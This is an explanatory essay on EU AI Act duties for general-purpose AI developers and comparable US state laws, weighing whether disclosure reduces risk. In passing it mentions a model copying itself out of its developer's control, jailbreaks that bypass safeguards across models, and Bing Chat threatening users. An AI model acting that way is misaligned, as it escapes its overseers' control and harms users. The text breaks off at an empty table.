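# Whether EU-style transparency laws for AI developers reduce the risks of advanced AI

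## What the EU rules and their American counterparts require

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has a chapter on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. Since 2 August 2025, the developers have had to document their new models, publish a summary of the training material and, for the most capable models, report serious incidents to a regulator. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar core requirements for the largest developers.

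Supporters of such laws argue that disclosure lowers the risk of large-scale harm because regulators and outsiders can act on what they learn. Some critics reply that disclosure becomes mere paperwork if nobody checks it, and others say the rules' burdens outweigh their benefits. To judge these arguments, it helps to know what the laws require of companies. The label "transparency law" is a little misleading, because most of what the AI Act makes a developer write down never reaches the public, and several of the duties don't involve writing anything down.

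### Which models the AI Act covers

The law defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive and the enforcer of these rules, has set a numerical indicator. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations in total (each is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is low, since a model with about one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) typically reaches it when trained on a large dataset. The threshold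 is only an indicator, so the rules can exclude a narrow model above it or cover a versatile one below it.

The duties apply to the *provider*, the Act's term for the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company can be based anywhere, and both selling online access to a model and offering it for download count as placing it on the market. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to make the original, and even then it has to document only its own changes.

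The Act places heavier duties on developers of a smaller group of models, those with *systemic risk*. This is its term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, classifies models by capability and uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold. The law presumably uses a proxy because a company knows its computing budget before it knows what the finished model can do.

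A provider can contest the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, and it can argue in that notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can change the threshold as training methods improve.

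### Who receives the information

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. Only one requires them to publish a document, a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. Providers fill in a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The Commission's FAQ groups this duty with copyright, which fairly describes its main use. The summary can give a newspaper or a photographer some indication of whether a developer used their work, but there is no reason to expect it to show whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

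The developer must give more information to firms that build on its model, which the Act calls downstream providers, and must do so without waiting for a request. This documentation has to cover the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the technical requirements for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. A company that puts a model into recruitment software, for example, needs this information because it has its own legal duties and cannot meet them without understanding the model's limits. The developer may still protect trade secrets.

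The most detailed file is the technical documentation, which describes the model's architecture, training, testing, evaluation results, computing resources and energy consumption. The AI Office must request this file, stating the legal basis and purpose, and national authorities must go through the Office to get it. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which many providers can use to meet the duty, marks whether each item is for the Office, national authorities or downstream firms. Because the file is handed over only on request, it normally stays with the developer. The Office must keep anything it obtains confidential.

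The fourth duty in Article 53 is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' opt-outs. This duty requires action rather than disclosure, and the article does not require the provider to send the policy to anyone.

Developers who release a model under a free licence and make its parameters public do not have to prepare the technical file or the downstream documentation. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

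For those models *Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, adds four more duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and document that testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay";
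- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these four duties requires publication. Of the eight duties in the two articles, only one guarantees the public a document, and that document concerns training data. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* objected that this arrangement leaves the public out, and proposed adding public transparency reporting.

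There are good reasons to keep some of the material confidential. A detailed account of how a model's safeguards work is useful to people who want to defeat them, and a developer will be franker with a regulator bound to secrecy than with its competitors. But the Act therefore gives journalists, researchers and customers rather little they can use to put pressure on developers. The benefit of disclosure to the regulator depends heavily on what the AI Office asks for and what it can do with the answers.

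### Duties to disclose and duties to act

Of the four duties in Article 55 of the Act, only incident reporting is purely a duty to inform someone, though people often argue about the Act as if it contained only disclosure duties. A provider that evaluated its model, found a serious danger, described it accurately and then did nothing would be in breach, because the law also requires it to mitigate the risk. A provider with weak security would likewise be in breach, even if it reported the weakness honestly.

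The distinction between duties to disclose and duties to reduce risk affects how to interpret any evidence. If dangerous releases become rarer over the next few years, developers may have behaved better because a regulator was reading their files, or because the law told them to reduce risks, in which case they would have done the same without a reporting duty. The fall in risk would count in favour of the Act in both cases, but in favour of transparency only in the first. Likewise, showing that disclosure alone changes little would not show that Article 55 is useless.

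In practice, the disclosure duties are hard to separate from the duty to assess and mitigate risks. That duty is broad, and the AI Office will learn whether a company has met it largely from documents the company wrote, although the Commission can also demand access to the model itself.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is a few lines long and does not define an adequate evaluation or "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides the detail. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, which providers may follow to show that they meet the Act's duties. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few that develop the most advanced models.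 The transparency chapter provides a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires, and the copyright chapter gives similar detail on the required copyright policy.

According to the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met the Act's requirements. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the safety chapter and Meta among the companies that declined. A company that declines must still comply with the Act and use other adequate means to show the Commission that it does, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information.

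The safety and security chapter relies on two documents. The first is a *safety framework*, in which the developer explains how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. The developer must define these levels in measurable terms, based on what models can do, and include at least one that its current model has not reached. It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far. The developer must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework internally.

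The second document is the Model Report, which a developer prepares for each model before release (one report may cover several closely related models). It has to include:

- a detailed justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that the AI Office can look at raw behaviour as well as scores;
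- the safeguards and their known limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none;
- a high-level account of how the developer means to improve the model over the next six months.

The developer must give the Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can provide the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version with the justification without delay. The Code sets no waiting period for the Office to read the report and approve the release, so a model can be in use across Europe before an official has finished reading. The developer must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

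Signatories publish only summaries of the framework and the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They first remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. The Code does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the decision presumably rests initially with the developer. If a model qualifies as at least as safe as one already assessed, the developer does not need to publish a summary of its Model Report.

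The Code also contains the scheme's strongest duty to act. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce and reassess them, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. On paper, this rule can stop development as well as release, but the developer writes the criteria for "acceptable", applies them and reports the result. The Code limits this freedom by requiring a safety margin and a reasoned justification, though the company still makes the first judgement.

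### Deadlines for reporting incidents

For serious incidents the Code replaces "without undue delay" with a scale. The developer must send a first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out of the developer's control;
- ten days for a person's death;
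- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The deadline for reporting a breach is shorter than the deadline for reporting a death, probably because a stolen model or a failing power grid can go on causing harm while officials wait, which makes early notice more useful. A reasonable suspicion that the model directly or indirectly led to the harm is enough to trigger the duty to report, and the Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

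The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. Because a company that didn't look would seldom become aware, the Code tells signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and downstream firms about any direct channels for reporting. The first report covers basic facts, including the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response, but the root cause analysis can come later. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Commission has also published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

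### The timetable

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for models that reached the EU market on or after that date. For the first year, the Commission could not enforce them, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole Code as acting in good faith. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a model released the day before the duties began can go two years without the required documentation.

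In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its main rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the amendment did not change when enforcement begins for general-purpose models. Article 50's separate transparency rules began to apply in August 2026. They require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at synthetic content, but do not affect what developers disclose about the risks of their models.

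### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, a briefing by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, describes the law as built around a safety framework that each large developer must publish on its website. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, how it uses third parties, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

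SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes. However, as Kodama and Chen point out, a developer that violates its own published framework breaks the law, so each promise in the framework is binding. The law therefore requires developers to act as well as disclose, but lets them choose what they commit to do. This may lead a cautious legal department to promise less.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that legislators removed whistleblower protections from the final version. Illinois' SB 315 is similar but also requires third-party evaluation. In the table below, a dash marks a missing figure; the statute may still set one.

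| Law | Threshold | Public documents | Reports to government | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | 10^23 operations (indicative) for basic duties; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 | Summary of training content; summaries of safety framework and Model Report where necessary for systemic risk | Technical documentation on request; full framework and Model Report; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
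| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, more detailed than California's | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | — |
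| Illinois SB 315 | — | Safety framework | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | — |

The difference in thresholds could matter a good deal. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. It concluded that California's criteria would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. That is probably an undercount, because it includes only models for which Epoch AI has an estimate, and SB 53 also applies to developers that have only begun training a model of that size. Kodama and Chen treat Google and Anthropic as covered too.

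The laws also differ in the harms they address. The American statutes address catastrophic risk, which California defines as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes such as weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and under them a single death can be a reportable incident.

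California's publication rules, though, are stricter than the EU's in one respect. Large developers must publish a framework whether or not anyone considers publication necessary, while in Europe the full framework goes to the AI Office and the public may get a summary. California also requires developers to summarise, every three months, the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally before customers have access to them. The Code has no close equivalent. These summaries and reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The incident reports are exempt from public-records law, and the public sees only an anonymised digest once a year.

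The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. In California, the same developer would face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

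## The case that disclosure duties reduce risk

The threat of a fine can make a company disclose information, but disclosure reduces risk only if the information changes what someone does. Supporters of disclosure laws think this can happen in several ways, some of which don't need a regulator.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of their case. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. The report does not endorse any bill, but SB 53 follows its approach, which it calls "trust but verify". Developers know far more about their models than officials do, so detailed technical rules written by government may be bad ones, but a government that leaves companies alone has to take their word on safety. Under "trust but verify", companies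 design their own safety practices but must disclose enough for others to check their claims.

Bommasani and colleagues describe transparency as a means to accountability, and say it often needs independent verification to work fully. They would therefore accept much of the objection in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders can't reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

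Disclosure duties also have support from people who are generally wary of regulation. John Bailey defends them in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and argues that it holds developers to safety commitments. For example, a law that prescribed a particular test for knowledge of biological weapons could be out of date before the legislature amended it, while a duty to publish whichever tests a company uses can stay the same as the tests improve. But a company with poor tests can comply just as easily, so the benefit depends on someone reacting to the quality of the tests.

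### From a disclosure to a safer model

Disclosure reduces risk most directly when a regulator learns of a danger in time to act. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can help an amateur attack a hospital's computer network. The developer describes the result in its Model Report, an official at the AI Office realises how serious it is, the Office presses for stronger safeguards, and the new safeguards work. All four steps must succeed for disclosure to prevent harm in this way.

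An illustrative calculation shows how quickly the odds fall. Say there is a 0.8 chance that the developer discloses the hazard, a 0.5 chance that an official then notices it, a 0.5 chance that the Office then acts in time, and a 0.6 chance that the fix then works. The chance that the whole chain holds is:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

Disclosure therefore leads to a fix for about one hazard in eight (0.12), even though each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail. Raising the chance that an official notices the hazard from 0.5 to 1 would double the result to 0.24, as would doubling the chance of action. Getting developers to disclose every hazard would raise it only to 0.15. With these numbers, a legislature would do better to pay for expert readers than to demand fuller reports. If developers disclosed only a fifth of hazards, demanding fuller reports would be the better choice.

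This calculation overstates the benefit by including hazards the company might have fixed without any law. But it also leaves out the other readers of a public disclosure, who could increase the benefit. Suppose a large customer reads it too and has the same chances as the official at the last three links. Each then has a 15 per cent chance of getting a disclosed hazard fixed. If their successes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 28 per cent (1 − 0.85²), and multiplying by 0.8 gives 22 per cent overall.

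Supporters can therefore accept that each route is unreliable and still think the combination worthwhile. However, extra readers could never raise the total above 80 per cent in this example, because they can't act on a hazard the developer didn't disclose. Their chances are also unlikely to be independent, since a vague report would probably mislead all of them.

A developer can disclose only what it knows. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology. They want independent researchers to test models too, with legal protection because terms of service often prohibit this research.

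Disclosure can help a regulator even if it reveals no specific hazard. An agency with a small staff can't investigate every developer equally, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that knowing how each company handles safety helps the agency decide where to look. If one company reports much less thorough testing than its competitors, the agency can start there.

### Promises that become enforceable

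A published safety framework can also reduce risk by turning a promise into a legal obligation. If a large developer's framework says it will not release a model until its safeguards have passed a certain test, and the company releases one anyway, it has violated California's SB 53. The state's attorney general has to prove only that the company broke its commitment, not that the model is dangerous, which could involve a long technical dispute. If the threat of a penalty makes the company keep its promise, the law can reduce risk without a court case.

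This route needs a public enforcer, but others can detect violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, accepts in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their own commitments, but objects that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

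Whistleblowers are probably the most useful check on whether a company follows its published framework, because employees can see what the company actually does. Bommasani and colleagues note that many existing whistleblower protections focus on violations of the law, so an employee who reports a breach of company safety policy may have no protection. A law that makes the policy binding should help, because breaching the policy would then also break the law.

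The European version makes it harder for outsiders to notice breaches, because a journalist or customer who sees only a summary of the framework may not know what the company promised. The AI Office therefore has to catch more of them itself.

### Patterns across companies

Incident reports are supposed to reveal problems that no single company can see. A developer that learns of one strange attack on its model may dismiss it as a quirk, but an official who receives similar reports from three developers can recognise a common weakness and warn other developers.

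Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards, can work on models other than the one they were written for. This is a technical reason to expect different models to share weaknesses. They also argue that incident reports can reveal harms nobody anticipated. A regulator who asks for test results has to decide in advance which dangers matter, so asking about any serious harm can reveal dangers the regulator hadn't considered.

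This mechanism needs a central body more than the others do, because someone has to collect reports from several companies and have time to read them. That can be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the American cybersecurity agency CISA will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents, although they think the benefits are likely to be far greater. They recommend starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so that trivial reports don't distract from serious ones, and letting users submit voluntary reports in addition to developers' mandatory ones.

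The current laws also divide the reports among several governments, so officials in Brussels and California could each receive only some of the reports needed to see a pattern. As a partial remedy, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that American states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

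Even a well-staffed office can find patterns only in the reports it receives. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes a similar case in AI. It says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be partly to blame.

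### Customers, investors and courts

Customers and investors can respond to a public disclosure without waiting for a regulator. A bank choosing between two models might avoid the one whose developer admits to weak security, and losing that business would give the developer a reason to improve. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* suggests that transparency reports and risk assessments will become normal expectations in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. Neither the prediction nor the legal advice shows that a developer has lost a customer or an investor because of what it disclosed.

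Customers may also be a weak check on the worst risks. A bank cares a lot about whether a model will leak its data, but much less about whether a stranger could use the same model to make a weapon, because most of that harm would fall on other people. Investors may care more if they think the developer could be liable.

That liability could come from the ordinary law of negligence, under which a victim can claim damages from a company that failed to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States because courts look to customs and standards when they decide what counts as reasonable. If most developers publicly report running a certain safety test before release, a developer that skipped the test will find its choice harder to defend.

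A company can also breach its duty of care while following industry custom. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly had no receiver, but the court still found a breach because a receiver would have cost little compared with the lost cargo. The same reasoning could count against an AI developer that omitted a cheap precaution, even if its competitors omitted it too. Published frameworks would help the victim's lawyers show that the precaution existed and that other companies could afford it.

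In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) go further and propose giving courts explicit power to compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its peers. Companies would then have a reason to keep up with the best published practice. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed, including the EU, had given courts this power.

Careful companies could benefit from this too. Kierans and colleagues describe research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they govern themselves as well as on whether they meet the legal minimum. The judges, lawyers and insurers in that research confirmed that thorough documentation could reduce an operator's liability and improve its access to insurance and finance. If AI insurers behaved the same way,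 a well-documented safety programme would partly pay for itself.

Lawsuits don't require an AI regulator, but the victim must be able to prove what caused the harm, and the defendant must be able to pay for it. Both are doubtful in a catastrophe, where the damage could exceed the company's entire value. Lawsuits are also a less certain route in Europe, since the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

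### Changes inside the companies

Developers can learn from each other's disclosures. If one company publishes a better way to test for dangerous capabilities, engineers elsewhere can adopt it without any official's involvement. Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure combined with outside verification to produce a "race to the top", because a company that fell behind would be visible and attract scrutiny. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* applies the idea to safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Developers would publish them so scientists and the public could evaluate them and offer feedback, without needing a regulator's approval.

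The laws seem to have affected what companies write. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's comparison of developers' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached. It also found that these frameworks have "weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI released a new governance framework, designed to align with the three states' laws, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. This is decent evidence that laws influence documents, but little evidence about whether companies have copied each other's better practices. They could also copy the least demanding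 document that satisfies the law.

Disclosure duties could reduce risk even if nobody outside the company reads what it discloses. A developer that must report test results has to run the tests, and may find a hazard it would otherwise have missed. It can then fix the hazard before it reports. The regulator matters here only because it might punish a company that leaves out the results.

This effect may be larger than it sounds, because companies have a reason not to write about dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help the other side in a lawsuit, and they cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) as a case in which such internal records hurt the company. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer its engineers to raise concerns in conversation, if at all. A legal duty to document risks counters this incentive, because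 failing to keep a record is then itself a violation.

However, a company can complete an assessment without thinking hard about it. Kierans and colleagues cite a study that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. A written assessment is most likely to help if the people who write it have some influence over the release.

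### Why voluntary disclosure may fall short

The leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required it, but supporters of a legal duty argue that a company that chooses what to disclose will tend to choose what makes it look good. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes became hostile and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, they say, never published a report on the decisions that had led to them, although other developers could have learned from one.

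Older industries provide worse examples. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies publicly emphasised doubt, and ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues use both cases to show what can happen when an industry holds the best evidence about its own risks, but say they aren't attributing the same motives to AI companies.

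Companies can also easily abandon voluntary commitments. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, though the group is campaigning for binding standards and so has an interest in describing the record this way. Even a well-intentioned company faces embarrassment if it alone admits a flaw, and a law that requires every company to disclose reduces that disadvantage. Brookings similarly says that SB 53 levels the playing field by codifying what major companies already claim to do.

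### Evidence for later rules

Supporters think policymakers should not wait for better evidence before requiring disclosure, because companies hold so much of the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", a term borrowed from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Policymakers may adopt rules that turn out to be useless if they act early, or be too late to prevent the harm if they wait.

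Casper and colleagues try to resolve the dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, because a mistaken ban does harm, but it is a reason to introduce documentation duties sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. A government that demands proof of danger before it requires companies to share their test results could wait indefinitely, since the proof may be in those results.

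This argument supports the AI Act's duties to document models and report incidents, but not its substantive rule that developers must hold back models whose risks are unacceptable. It also depends on paperwork being a small burden. Casper and colleagues call the downside of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the possible harms from AI, but critics of the laws dispute this.

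Still, the argument appeals to people who disagree about stricter rules. Casper and colleagues wrote partly in response to a 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen others, who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Five of those seventeen, including Bommasani, later led, wrote or advised on the California Report, which recommends several forms of "evidence-generating policy". Both groups want developers to disclose more now, though they may still disagree about when to ban something.

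Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, presented SB 53 as a blueprint for this kind of policy. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, again described the law as a way to gather evidence, and called it a "critical first step". They think California still needs to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both *Trust but Verify* and the California Report, so the newer report is more a continuation of the earlier one than an independent endorsement. Another of its writers now works at Anthropic, a third has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI.

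The evidence could also show that a feared risk is small and so let lawmakers avoid an unnecessary rule. If it shows that the risk is serious, a legislature still has to respond. Casper and colleagues stress this in answering the worry that disclosure is a slippery slope to heavier regulation. They say later rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers to adopt them.

That makes this the slowest of the mechanisms, and its value depends largely on how fast AI develops. New York enacted its law in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027. If lawmakers took as long to respond to what developers disclose this year, their new rules would take effect too late for the models that prompted them.

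## The case that disclosure without verification becomes paperwork

Basing later rules on developers' disclosures makes sense only if the disclosures are accurate. Critics who want more than transparency mostly accept that disclosure can help, but they object that a developer chooses its own tests, judges its own results and writes its own account, so it can comply without making anything safer. Some supporters of disclosure share the worry. Bommasani, who helped lead the California Report, co-wrote *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which warns that transparency rules can end up "merely symbolic".

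### What compliance theatre would look like

This failure is usually called compliance theatre. People can apply the phrase to any law they dislike, so it needs a testable definition. A transparency law produces compliance theatre if developers write more documents but don't change their testing, release decisions or safeguards.

Suppose a company spends two weeks testing each model for dangerous abilities and has never delayed a release because of the results. After a disclosure law takes effect, it publishes an 80-page framework and a 200-page report on every model, but it still tests for two weeks and ignores bad results, and outsiders can still defeat its safeguards in an afternoon. The disclosures would then be theatre, because the company's conduct would be the same as before. If the company instead began to hold models back after bad results, its conduct would have changed, even if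 the reports were tedious.

Unchanged conduct isn't always a bad sign. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that checked its chatbot against Article 50 of the AI Act, the separate duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. The team found that the chatbot already met the duty, partly through an introductory message, so the only compliance work was writing a file to record this. The definition of theatre should therefore also require that the unchanged conduct leaves in place a risk the law was supposed to reduce.

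For the largest developers, a good compliance record is weak evidence that a law has changed anything, because many of the rules describe things they already claimed to do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* found that, for most of the Code's safety and security measures, at least five companies' documents contained relevant passages. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

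### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

Shen and colleagues studied laws about training data rather than safety. They identify three places where these laws fail, and each has a counterpart in the safety rules.

The specification gap is the mismatch between a law's aim and the information it requires. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her personal data needs a way to search the training set for it. California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires only a general statement about whether the data includes personal information, so even an honest disclosure would not answer her question. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to offer such a search. Similarly, SB 53 aims to reduce catastrophic risk, but a developer can satisfy much of it by accurately describing an inadequate process.

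The EU's Code of Practice narrows this gap by asking for detailed evidence about each model, but it lets developers define acceptable risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that laws of this kind do not define acceptable risk in numbers or provide a technical method for showing that a system meets the definition.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues use American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later abandoned random sampling. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in food, but it is extremely hard to tell from a finished model whether its developer described the training data correctly. Outsiders can check some safety disclosures by repeating tests on a released model,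 but they can't confirm how well the company protects the model from theft or how the model behaved before the company added safeguards.

Weak enforcement also gives developers a reason to disclose less. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer that fully discloses its training data may invite a copyright lawsuit, which could cost far more than the penalty for disclosing too little. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage companies from recording safety hazards.

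The third gap, the impact gap, is between compliance and the change in behaviour that lawmakers wanted. Disclosure closes it only if readers understand the information, have an alternative to the product, and react in a way that pushes the company in the right direction. When food companies had to disclose sesame as an allergen, more of them reported it as an ingredient because they were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting. An AI developer could similarly list every conceivable risk, so that nobody could accuse it of an omission and few readers would notice the serious one.

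Shen and colleagues recommend improving disclosure laws rather than abandoning them. They want each law to have a clear objective, a standard format and a role for intermediaries, such as journalists and academics, who can interpret the material. They also credit the EU with real enforcement mechanisms. Their criticism is therefore mostly about how disclosure laws are designed, and Europe's standard forms already address part of it.

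### How SB 53 scored at Stanford

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* criticizes California's law, SB 53, more directly. It rates the law against ten principles on a four-level scale, on which 0 means absent, 1 vague and 2 partial. Security, transparency and cooperation scored highest, at 2. Five principles, including safety and accountability, scored 1, and data stewardship and explainability scored 0. The analysis concludes that SB 53 gives the public a "disclosure of intentions" when controlling catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

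The ten principles belong to a set of 37 called the AI Life Cycle Core Principles. According to Stanford Law School's *Turning AI Governance Into Operational Infrastructure* (2026), their author began building the framework in 2023 because people used words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" too loosely. Stanford Law School's *From List to Restatement-Like Framework* (2026) says the framework drew on published standards and enforcement practice. It is still one author's view of what a good AI law contains, and the ratings depend heavily on how he applies it. The same project has scored SB 53 three times, and the table shows the scores for a selection of principles (a dash marks a missing score).

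| Principle | Draft bill, August 2025 (out of 5) | Enacted law, gap analysis (four levels, from 0) | Enacted law, companion essay (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
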